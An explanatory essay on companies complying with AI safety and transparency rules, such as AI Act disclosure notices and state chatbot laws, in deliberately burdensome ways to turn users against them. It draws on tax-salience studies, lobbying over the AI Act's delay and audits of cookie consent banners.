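# Complying with AI safety rules in ways that turn users against them

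## What does it mean to comply with a rule in order to discredit it?

Strategic compliance is the practice of obeying a rule in a needlessly burdensome way, so that the people who bear the burden will blame the rule and want it gone. The company stays within the law but chooses a way of complying that deprives its users of time, money, privacy or a function they liked, and it presents the loss as the lawmaker's doing. The tactic now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because the European Union and several American states have recently begun to apply safety and transparency rules to AI developers, and some of those rules affect what users see. Few cases involving AI have been documented, and most of what is known about the tactic comes from older disputes over website consent banners, city and national laws for online platforms, and the EU's competition rules for the largest of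 those platforms.

Suppose a law requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and three companies obey it in different ways. The first puts a plain line of text, "You are chatting with an AI", above the text box. The second covers the whole screen with a notice before every answer, makes the user press a button to get past it, and prints "Required by EU law" at the top. The third switches its chatbot off in the countries where the law applies and posts a message regretting that it can't offer the service there "because of the law".

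The companies are invented, but the duty comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. In its guidelines on that article, the European Commission (2026) lets providers choose any appropriate technique for telling people. The information must be clear, come no later than the first interaction, and suit children, older people and people with disabilities if they are likely to be among the users. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough. The Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction "likely to suffice in most instances", and it asks providers to avoid disrupting the user's experience or showing so many notices that people stop reading them. So the single line of text is roughly what the Commission had in mind, and the full-screen notice before every answer goes far beyond it.

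What makes the full-screen notice a candidate for strategic compliance is the combination of four conditions:

1. The rule leaves the company a choice about how to comply.
2. The company picks an option that burdens users more than another lawful and workable option would have.
3. The company leads users to blame the rule for the burden.
4. The company stands to gain if lawmakers repeal or weaken the rule.

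If the law gives a company no choice about how to comply, the lawmaker is responsible for the burden on users. A company that showed a full-screen notice before every answer because a statute required it would only be following the law, however much its users hated the notice. To show that a burden was avoidable, a critic has to identify a less intrusive option that was lawful and technically feasible at the time. A company can shift blame to the law through a label, a press statement or an email to customers, and it need not lie to do so. If the law requires a notice but not a full-screen one, the label "Required by EU law" can still mislead, because few users will know which part the law covers. Companies do not always gain from discrediting a rule. A large developer may welcome one that its smaller rivals struggle to meet, and would then have little reason to turn anyone against it.

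The four conditions are useful because an outsider can in principle check them, but they don't establish the company's purpose. A company with cautious lawyers, an honest label and a financial interest in repeal could meet all four by accident. Calling its compliance "strategic" adds the claim that it chose the burden so that the rule would be blamed, and companies rarely write that down. Any accusation must therefore distinguish what the company did, what it said about it, and what other people infer.

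### Creative, symbolic and cosmetic compliance

For decades, legal scholars have studied companies that obey rules in bad faith, but mostly companies trying to avoid a rule's effects rather than discredit it. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) sorts taxpayers by how they respond to a tax bill. Some pay willingly, some pay and complain, some hide the money, and some have their lawyers restructure their affairs so that the unwelcome law no longer covers them. McBarnet calls this last response creative compliance, which means keeping to the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it.

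One of McBarnet's examples of this technique is the "orphan subsidiary". British company law in the 1980s required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled who sat on its board. So a parent would set up a new company with two classes of shares, keep one half and give the other half to its bank. Each appointed half the directors. Because the parent owned no more than half the equity and did not control the board's composition, the new company did not count as a subsidiary. But the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so the parent controlled every decision while the new company's risky borrowing stayed out of the group accounts.

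The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a milder practice, symbolic compliance, in American workplaces after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do about it, and employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman argued that these structures could signal an employer's respect for the law while hiring and promotion went on much as before, and that judges gradually came to treat the structures as evidence of compliance.

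In many fields, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes prevent misconduct. Their outward signs are easy to copy, and a court reviewing a violation has trouble telling a working programme from an imitation, so a firm can gain protection from liability, and a good name in the market, without changing its behaviour.

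In each of these literatures, the company can tolerate the rule because it has removed all or most of the rule's effect, so it has no pressing need to see the rule repealed. Strategic compliance, by contrast, fulfills the rule's purpose. A company that makes users click through a full-screen notice before every answer does inform them that the answers come from a machine, but so obtrusively that it damages public support for the rule.

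Strategic compliance also differs from the orphan subsidiary in needing publicity. The orphan subsidiary depended on avoiding attention, and once regulators took an interest, Parliament rewrote the definition in the Companies Act 1989 to cover control in any form. A company that complies strategically achieves nothing if users don't notice the annoyance or don't connect it with the law.

McBarnet observed that rigid, detailed rules are the easiest to work around, and described a shift towards broad principles as one response. But broad principles also give a company more freedom over how to comply, which is the first requirement for strategic compliance. Drafters who use them to prevent workarounds may therefore make strategic compliance easier.

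People use "malicious compliance" to mean both creative compliance and compliance meant to discredit a rule. The Repair Association's *Malicious Compliance with Right to Repair Laws*, a campaign group's complaint about device makers, defines the phrase as obeying the letter of a law and ignoring its spirit. Its main example is Apple. The group accuses Apple of shaping California's repair law so that it could comply without changing anything, and of still requiring owners to pair new parts with the device through Apple's own software. If the accusation is right, this is creative compliance, since Apple's aim would be to protect a profitable repair business under a law that stays in force. The complaint gives no evidence that Apple wanted its customers to resent the right to repair.

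### Lobbying, leaving and playing safe

A company that dislikes a rule can tell legislators so. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California's law on catastrophic AI risks lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Lobbyists argue with lawmakers about a law's text, and the product stays the same for users. In strategic compliance, the company instead uses its product to turn users against the rule, and those users may not know that they are part of a campaign.

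Leaving a market is harder to classify. A developer that withdraws a service because compliance would cost more than the service earns there has made an ordinary business decision, and it is telling the truth when it cites the law. That explanation is less convincing from the chatbot company in the example, because adding a line of text costs almost nothing. The test is whether the company could have stayed cheaply but left anyway, with a message to users that blamed the legislature. When the duties are expensive, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, outsiders often can't tell whether the company had an affordable way to comply.

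The hardest case is honest over-compliance, where a company discloses more than it must out of caution. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. An extra notice looks cheap to a legal department compared with a fine of that size. The guidelines also push cautious companies towards more disclosure in places. A provider may skip the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine, but the Commission limits that exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings such as AI companions or health advice. It also wants AI agents, which carry out tasks like booking or buying for someone, to identify themselves at key steps and at every new interaction.

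Krawiec saw the same mechanism in corporate compliance generally, where even firms that sincerely mean to obey build larger compliance programmes than they need because the law treats firms without elaborate ones harshly. A company may have its chatbot keep reminding people that it is an AI out of a similar fear, without hoping to get the rule repealed.

### The AI rules in question

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the duties that ordinary users are most likely to notice. It divides them between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use those systems professionally. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers have two duties. The first is disclosure, which means telling people directly that they are interacting with an AI. The second is marking, which means putting a machine-readable sign, such as a watermark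 or signed metadata, into generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect where they came from. The marking methods must be effective and robust as far as that is technically feasible, taking cost into account, and standard editing is exempt. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

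These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The only extension came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June. It gave generative systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output, according to *You Talkin’ to Me*, a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray. That date has passed, so old and new systems now have the same obligation. National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, which includes the best-known chatbots. Following a voluntary code of practice is one recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules.

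A different part of the Act governs general-purpose models, the large models on which many products run. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of freely licensed open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including adversarially, and assess and reduce the dangers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

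Companies have owed these model-level duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from a year later. The Commission can now demand information or access to a model, require further safety measures, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The AI Office still prefers to start with a technical conversation with the company, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Users see very little of this on their screens, because the paperwork goes to officials and business customers, and the training summary is a public document that nobody has to click through.

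American laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are similar. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted them, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is much the same but has a 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

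The companion-chatbot laws, which cover AI systems that people treat as friends, partners or confidants, affect users much more directly. New York's has been in force since November 2025. As enacted, it requires a notice at the start of an interaction that the companion is not human, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also give a reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break. Both states also require a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. Because the three-hour rules set only a minimum frequency, an operator that interrupts a teenager every ten minutes also complies, but the operator chose that interval, not the legislature.

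It is unclear whether any of the state laws will last, which gives developers who dislike them some hope. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte under which federal law would override the states' laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also displace state AI laws, but would replace them with a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. A developer that helped turn the public against the state rules could end up subject to these federal rules instead.

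## How could a burden on users lead to repeal, and when would it pay a company?

For a burden to lead to repeal, users have to notice it, blame the law for it, and complain enough that lawmakers would rather change the law than defend it. If any of these steps fails, the company has annoyed its customers and still faces the same law. The evidence is piecemeal, and the best of it is about taxes, because economists have long suspected that people resist visible taxes more than hidden ones.

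### Making the cost visible

Some economists have defended burdens on taxpayers because they think the burdens keep voters aware of the tax. Americans spend about ten cents on record-keeping and filing for every dollar the income tax raises. Amy Finkelstein's *E-ZTAX* (2009) reports that, for this reason, policymakers and economists often oppose cutting that cost. Milton Friedman helped introduce the withholding of income tax from wages during the Second World War and later regretted it, because he believed that a less visible tax had helped the government grow.

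Finkelstein tested the idea on American toll roads, bridges and tunnels. Drivers who pay cash have to count out the toll, while drivers with an electronic tag don't. In a survey of 214 people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show, 85% of the electronic payers misjudged the toll they had paid that day, compared with 31% of the cash payers. Finkelstein then collected toll histories for 123 facilities, averaging 50 years each, and examined how tolls changed after each facility adopted electronic payment. Finkelstein estimates that once drivers were paying about 60% of tolls electronically, tolls were 20 to 40% higher than they would have been with cash alone.

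The electronic payers who got the toll wrong guessed $1.33 too high on average, on a road where the typical toll was about $1.15. So the higher tolls probably didn't depend on drivers underestimating what they paid, and the act of handing over the money seems to have mattered more.

In *The Hated Property Tax*, Cabral and Hoxby (2012) studied a much larger bill. Many American homeowners pay their property tax with one or two big cheques a year, but about half of those with mortgages pay through escrow, which folds the tax into their regular payments to the lender. Owners with escrow reported their tax much less accurately than similar owners who wrote cheques. How common escrow is in an area depends partly on which banks lend there, because escrow is more profitable for banks with a large mortgage-servicing business. Cabral and Hoxby used the size of these banks' servicing businesses, counting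 only banks that did most of their work in other states, to separate the effect of escrow from local opinion about taxes.

They found that property tax rates were higher where escrow was more common, by about one standard deviation for each standard deviation of escrow. The abstract of the paper's 2015 revision has "decrease" here, which looks like a slip because it contradicts both the paper's own model and Econlib's summary. Buyers see the property tax before they buy a house, whether or not they later have escrow, so escrow can't have changed what they were willing to pay and must have affected tax rates through politics.

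Cabral and Hoxby also report that Americans dislike the property tax the most of any tax but say that governments spend its revenue the best. People can evidently resent how they pay for something and still approve of what it pays for. So a company that wants users to hate a safety rule doesn't have to persuade them that safety is worthless.

Making a cost visible can also reduce sales, though. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) had a grocery store post tax-inclusive prices for 750 products, such as cosmetics, for three weeks. The store normally added the 7.375% sales tax only at the till (NBER, *When Taxpayers Ignore Less Visible Taxes*). Demand fell by 8%, although the tax stayed the same. Cabral and Hoxby caution that unfamiliar price tags may simply have confused shoppers over so short a period. If the result holds more widely, a company that draws attention to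 the cost of a legal requirement should expect to lose some business.

All of this evidence concerns money, and an AI notice usually takes only a few seconds of a user's time. People also learn to dismiss a familiar notice without reading it. A missing feature, or a delay before every answer, would be harder to get used to.

### Getting the law blamed

We can learn little about blame from the tax studies, because people know that governments levy taxes. But a user who sees a full-screen notice in a chatbot might blame the legislature, the company, or no one in particular.

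In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters can punish a politician for a cost only if they perceive it, connect it with a government action, and see that a particular legislator contributed to it. He called such costs traceable. Voters are more likely to notice a cost if it is large, if it comes soon after the decision, if they live or work near others who bear it, and if an "instigator" has reason to point it out.

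A company that complies strategically acts as its own instigator. The label "Required by EU law" connects the notice with a government action just when the notice is annoying users. The label does much less to identify a responsible legislator. The Commission proposed the AI Act, and the European Parliament and the governments of the 27 member states adopted it, so an annoyed user has no obvious person to vote against. A US state law with a well-known sponsor is an easier target because users can blame the sponsor.

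Users may not blame the law even when a company names it. In August 2026 Anthropic said that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic itself then faced criticism, while experts who had chaired the drafting of the EU's transparency code defended watermarking against the charge that it worsens AI writing. So some of the blame fell on the company and some on the rule. This is only one episode, and much weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the label and asked users whom they held responsible.

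Competitors can also undermine a company's claim that the law is to blame. If one chatbot interrupts every answer and another, under the same law, puts a single line above the text box, users can see that the law did not require the interruption.

### From annoyance to a changed law

Even a user who blames the law may do nothing about it, because a few lost seconds are rarely worth the effort of writing to a legislator. Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen, in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), explain why large platforms have an advantage here. Millions of people depend on them every day, and lawmakers know that these users may take the company's side if a regulation threatens the service. A platform can also contact its users directly and let them send a ready-made complaint with one tap, as several have done in campaigns against local laws.

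Culpepper and Thelen also say this alliance can break down, because users are citizens as well as consumers, and a scandal over something like privacy can turn them against a company whose service they enjoy. That could make the tactic a poor fit for AI safety rules. The company needs people to react to the notice as impatient customers, but a notice about whether they are talking to a machine may prompt them to think about what the company is doing.

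The evidence is better that officials respond to costs voters notice. Finkelstein found that toll-setting followed the election calendar and that this pattern weakened as electronic payment spread, as one would expect if officials had less to fear from drivers. American property tax "revolts" have produced legal limits that lasted many years. Between 1970 and 2000, property taxes fell from 3.3% to 2.5% of GDP, while other taxes rose from 28.9% to 35.5%.

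Presentation alone can change how people vote, at least in a laboratory. Cabral and Hoxby describe an experiment in which Rupert Sausgruber and Jean-Robert Tyran had people earn money in a trading game and then vote on taxing the trades. When the tax was indirect, 90% of inexperienced participants voted for proposals that were against their own interest, but 90% voted against when the same tax was direct. Participants learned somewhat from repeated votes, so the effect may fade with experience.

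These results probably don't apply directly to AI rules. American voters can often limit a property tax by referendum, but chatbot users who dislike an EU regulation have no such vote. Lawmakers can also keep the rule and forbid the annoying way of complying with it, which the company won't like.

### When the tactic pays

A company that cares only about profit should burden its users if

q × B > c + f

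Here q is how much the burden raises the chance of repeal, and B is what repeal would be worth to the company. The revenue it loses because users leave or spend less is c, and f is the expected penalty, the size of a fine times its probability. If lawmakers were going to repeal the rule anyway, q is close to zero however angry users get. If the burden provokes lawmakers into tightening the rule, q can be negative.

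Whether burdening users pays a company can easily change with the assumptions. As an invented example, suppose repeal would be worth €500 million to a chatbot company, and a full-screen notice before every answer would raise the chance of repeal by 2 percentage points. The expected gain is then €10 million.

| Invented case | Expected gain (q × B) | Lost revenue (c) | Expected penalty (f) | Net result |
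|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users can easily switch | €10 million | €20 million | 0 | €10 million loss |
| Users find it hard to leave | €10 million | €4 million | 0 | €6 million gain |
| Users find it hard to leave, and a fine is possible | €10 million | €4 million | €7 million | €1 million loss |

The €7 million in the last row could be a one-in-ten chance of a €70 million fine. Although the company is obeying the rule, a regulator might decide that the notice manipulates users, or that its label misleads them, and fine the company under a different law.

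Two percentage points is also a large effect for a pop-up to have. As a rough guide, q is the product of four chances: that users notice the burden, that they blame the law, that enough of them complain, and that lawmakers then give way. If each chance is about 38%, q is about 2%. If the chance that users blame the law is only 10% and the other three stay the same, q drops to about 0.5% and the expected gain to under €3 million, which doesn't cover even the €4 million that the company loses when users find it hard to leave. The chances aren't really independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a company would care so much about the wording of the label.

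A slow repeal also makes the tactic less profitable, because the company loses revenue for as long as it keeps the burden in place. If c is €4 million a year and repeal takes three years, the cost is €12 million and the tactic no longer pays.

Competition weakens a company's incentive to burden its users in two ways. Users who dislike the notice can move to a competitor, which raises c. And if lawmakers repeal the rule, every competitor benefits, including those that did nothing. Suppose four equal companies would each gain €500 million from repeal. If one of them burdens its users and raises the chance of repeal by 2 percentage points, the expected gain to the industry is €40 million, but that company gets only €10 million of it. If c is €20 million, the campaign would benefit the four companies as a group but lose money for the one that ran it. Each company would therefore do best to keep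 its own notice short, pick up users who leave its rivals, and hope that a rival's notice leads the public to demand repeal.

Most of this changes if all four show the same notice. Users have nowhere better to go, so c falls for everyone, and they have no plainer chatbot to compare with and see that the burden was avoidable. Competitors who agreed on such a plan would risk an antitrust case, but they might not need to agree, since companies copy one another's designs and take similar legal advice.

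A single company has some of the same protection if its users can't easily leave. They may have years of saved conversations with its chatbot, an employer that has signed a long contract, or software built around its model. This makes the tactic more attractive for a dominant developer than for a small one, provided the dominant developer wants the rule repealed.

### Lobbying as the alternative

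A company would presumably consider whether lobbying officials could get the same result before it annoyed its own customers. Lobbying costs money but doesn't drive customers away, and companies can share the cost through their trade associations. In the invented example, the notice earned the company at most €6 million. If €3 million of lobbying raised the chance of repeal by the same 2 points, the company would net €7 million.

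The digital industry now spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023, according to *how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on lawmaking. The clearest test of what lobbying can do to an AI rule is the delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

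Governments were among the first to press for a delay. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and that the Czech Republic wanted at least two years. A month later, 46 executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). One of them ran Mistral, the French AI developer, but others came from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, which are not known mainly for AI.

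American companies wanted the delay too. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote Meta calling it "critical" to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement, and two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, asking for the duties to start at least 12 months after the technical standards are published. According to Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025), the Trump administration attacked the EU's digital rules more broadly, and the president threatened retaliatory tariffs over several of them.

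In July 2025, privacy and consumer groups, which speak for users, urged the Commission not to delay the AI Act or backtrack on it, as Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* reported.

The Commission held to its timetable that July, but on 19 November it proposed the delay itself. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, described the move as partly an attempt to "head off criticism from Big Tech". It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because there was also a respectable reason for waiting. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, and the standards didn't exist. The two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, when the European Parliament's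 research service last updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025). The regulation itself gives the late standards, the late appointment of national authorities and the resulting costs as the reasons for postponement.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compare the lobbyists' requests with the Commission's proposals and treat the close match as a sign of influence. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that DigitalEurope and other organisations have rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about their lobbying. The match is not enough to establish whether lobbying influenced the Commission, because officials could have reached the same conclusion from the missing standards. The second missed deadline also fell between the Commission's refusal in July and its change of mind in November.

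A narrower concession is easier to connect with particular companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council Parliament agree to water down AI Act* reported that EU governments and lawmakers took machinery out of the Act's direct scope after calls from Siemens and ASML. The executives had also wanted a pause for general-purpose models, but the duties for those models went ahead. DigitalEurope had asked the EU to abolish the registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed to drop it for systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk after all. The final regulation kept that registration but shortened the form.

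Strategic compliance could not have contributed to the postponement, because the high-risk duties had not yet begun and no company could have met them in a way that annoyed users. Companies won sixteen extra months for most of the duties through letters, meetings and the help of sympathetic governments, and delays at the standards bodies also helped. For the duty to mark AI-generated content, they won only four months, and only for existing systems. A developer that still wants that duty repealed now has to comply with it while fighting it.

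## Who made consent banners a nuisance, and what did regulators do about it?

A website that doesn't track its visitors doesn't need a consent banner. EU law requires a site to ask permission before storing or reading information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. As Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues explain in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), a site may remember a login, keep a shopping cart and set legally required security cookies without asking. It has to ask before tracking visitors across the web for advertising.

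So a tracking banner appears because a company chose to track people. Researchers have good evidence that many companies then made their banners harder to deal with than the law required, but much weaker evidence that the companies did so to turn people against the law.

### What the law asks for

The duty to ask for consent comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. At first it let sites track anyone who hadn't objected, but in 2009 the EU changed it to require permission in advance. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) traces the change to a scandal over Sony BMG music CDs that secretly installed anti-piracy software on customers' computers. People came to know the rule as the "Cookie Law", but it covers any reading or writing of data on a device, with or without cookies.

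The standard for permission comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a clear action. Pre-ticked boxes and scrolling down the page don't count. Regulators read these requirements to mean refusing must be as easy as accepting, and the GDPR itself says withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

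Little of this was new in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled that the older definition of consent had already excluded pre-ticked boxes. The possible fines did change, and Nouwens and colleagues suggest in their 2025 study that so many sites rushed to put up banners because they panicked about fines. Regulators then did little about online tracking for several years.

Neither law prescribes a pop-up. Under the GDPR's preamble, an electronic request for consent must not be "unnecessarily disruptive". A site that tracks people could show a narrow strip with two equal buttons and remember the answer. Regulators differ on some details. In France, closing a banner counts as refusing, but the Swedish regulator disagrees, and the Danish one objects to a green "accept" button. A company that operates across Europe can be honestly unsure about such points.

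### How hard sites made it to refuse

In September 2019, in the earliest of four large audits, Nouwens and colleagues scraped 680 popular UK sites, all of which used one of five leading consent management platforms, the firms that supply ready-made banners. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimal conditions: consent took a clear action, rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was ticked in advance. About a third treated actions such as visiting the site, scrolling or closing the notice as agreement. Where banners listed the companies that might track the visitor, the median list had 315 names, and the descriptions would have taken about half an hour to read.

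Later audits covered many more sites. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, built a crawler that clicked through the notices on popular sites in 15 countries. For the 2025 study, Nouwens and colleagues visited 254,148 sites in 31 countries and found banners on 67% of them. Only 15% of those banners met the study's minimum standard, which also required the two buttons to be about equally prominent. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, ran a detector called UMBRA on 14,000 sites, 2,000 of them from the EU, to look for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

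| Audit | Sites | How often refusing was harder than accepting, or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | 680 UK sites, crawled in September 2019 | 87% of sites had no equally quick way to reject everything |
| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2024 | 97,090 sites from a March 2023 list | 57% of notices with an "accept" button had no "reject" button |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | 254,148 sites, crawled in August and September 2024 | 55% of banners had no "reject" option on the first screen |
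| Singh and colleagues, 2026 | 2,000 EU sites, crawled between January and October 2025 | 61% took more clicks to refuse |

The audits counted different things, so the table doesn't measure a trend, but some features have improved. Most studies from 2020 found a "reject" option on fewer than 10% of banners, compared with 45% in 2024. Among banners with tick boxes, the share with boxes already ticked fell from about half to 17%. By 2025, Singh and colleagues no longer found banners that offered only "accept," with no way to refuse and no link to settings, and they credit regulators' fines. Many sites evidently still put refusal a click or two further away than acceptance.

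The detector behind the UMBRA figures may have missed many banners. It found them on only 838 of the 1,871 EU sites that loaded, or 45%, well below the 67% that Nouwens and colleagues found across Europe a year earlier. For the United States it found just 84. Singh and colleagues also count as dark patterns some designs that are not clearly illegal. They flag any banner that doesn't define cookies in plain language, which was nearly every banner in their global sample, although adding a definition would make a banner longer and probably more annoying. They concede that the law doesn't explicitly require a definition in all cases.

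Many sites also keep tracking visitors who click "reject". When Bouhoula and colleagues had their crawler click "reject", 65.4% of the 16,231 sites with such a button still used cookies for analytics or advertising. Among all sites with a notice, 73.4% set these cookies before the visitor had responded. The researchers used software to infer each cookie's purpose, which can produce errors, but a manual check of 500 sites suggested that about nine in ten of the ignored refusals it detected were real. The most popular sites were more likely than others to offer a "reject" button and also more likely to ignore refusals.

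These sites were breaking the law, so much of the banner problem is not strategic compliance. A site that asks for permission and then ignores the answer is closer to what Krawiec calls cosmetic compliance.

### What a missing button is worth

Nouwens and colleagues also tested how banner design affects people's answers. In their 2020 study, 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed a consent pop-up on every fourth page they visited. The researchers chose Americans because real banners in Europe would have interfered with the experiment. Each person saw eight designs several times while browsing normally, over a period of four days to three weeks.

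Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised the chance that people consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. In 93% of interactions, people never went beyond that screen. Showing more detailed choices there lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. The participants were few, young and mostly university-educated, but three later studies by other researchers also found that hiding the "reject" option raised consent, by 13, 19 and 30 points. Nouwens and colleagues review these studies in their 2025 paper.

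The experiment also compared a strip across the page with a barrier that blocked the page until the person answered. People who answered were equally likely to consent with either design, but visitors ignored the strip 3.6 times as often as the barrier. If a site gets no permission from someone who ignores the question, the barrier will therefore collect more consents overall. Bouhoula and colleagues found that 46.5% of the notices in their audit blocked the site until the visitor responded. The extra consents are a possible motive for a design that otherwise looks like a pointless burden on everyone.

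Audits can check a banner's design against legal standards, and experiments can measure its effect on consent, but neither can show whether a site's operator wanted to discredit the law. Bouhoula and colleagues looked for signs of bad faith by checking whether sites that blocked access also committed other violations, but the results were inconclusive. They believe sites ignore refusals because of "a combination of ignorance and malice", but they did not measure this, and even malicious operators may only have wanted the data.

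### Profit, defaults, caution or strategy?

Profit is the main explanation for why publishers made consent banners a nuisance. Suppose a publisher has a million visitors a month and all of them answer its banner. If hiding the "reject" button raises consent by 22 percentage points, the publisher can show targeted advertising to 220,000 more people a month. It benefits immediately, whatever happens to the law, while a company hoping for repeal would have to wait years and share the benefit with its competitors.

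The typical design also fits this explanation. One click on a bright "accept" button ends the interruption, and only people who want to refuse have to search through the settings. A company that wanted visitors to hate the law would have little reason to make accepting so quick. Better evidence of that motive would be a long delay before either button worked, which would burden everyone without producing extra consent, or a message blaming the EU. None of the four audits counted such messages. Bouhoula and colleagues left repeated interruptions, or "nagging", out of their results partly because they rarely saw any, although a crawler on a short visit would miss a site that asked again every week.

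Many site owners may have had no motive, because they just installed a banner that someone else had designed. In the 2025 study, platforms supplied at least 67% of all banners, and three of them, Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust, accounted for about 37% of those. Among Shopify banners, 65% met the minimum standard, compared with 41% for OneTrust, 17% for Usercentrics, 8% for CookieYes and 4% for Osano. The platform a site used accounted for 17.8% of the variance in compliance, compared with 0.8% for whether the national regulator had issued guidance and 0.1% for the site's popularity.

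That still leaves more than four-fifths of the variance unexplained, and careful site owners may choose careful suppliers. But there is other evidence that the platforms influence their customers. Nouwens and colleagues cite research showing that set-up tools defaulted to banners with no "reject" button or a faint one. Some platforms advertised that they could maximise consent and helped customers test which design got the most. So a small shop could install a banner designed to extract consent without thinking about it, while the platform had a commercial reason to offer one.

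Legal caution explains the number of banners better than it explains their design. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release about simplifying these rules, appears on a page with a cookie notice, even though the Council has no advertising to sell and says it uses the optional cookies only for anonymous statistics. In the 2025 study, 9% of banners offered no choice and probably just announced that the site used cookies. Such a banner can't obtain valid consent, and a site that doesn't need consent could put the information on an ordinary page, but a nervous or badly advised owner might well put one up anyway. Caution can't explain a missing "reject" button, though, because a cautious lawyer would tell the company to add one.

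The best-known accusation of deliberate sabotage comes from Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), who led a legal challenge to the advertising industry's consent system. The Ponemon Sullivan Report's *Cookie pop-ups, and the data behind them, ruled illegal* (2022) quotes him as saying that the pop-ups came from a "tracking industry attempt to undermine the law". Engadget's *Appeals court confirms that tracking-based online advertising is illegal in Europe* quotes a later statement in which he accuses technology companies of making the GDPR "a daily nuisance" when it should have protected people. The ICCL's *European Court of Justice finds IAB Europe responsible* quotes him calling the pop-ups "fake" and the whole arrangement a "charade".

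Ryan's target was the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard that the trade association IAB Europe developed and many banners use to pass people's answers to advertising companies. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that the framework broke the GDPR in several ways, and on 14 May 2025 a Brussels court largely agreed. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, write in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court upheld every infringement their clients had alleged. IAB Europe emphasised that the court rejected part of the authority's view of the association's responsibility.

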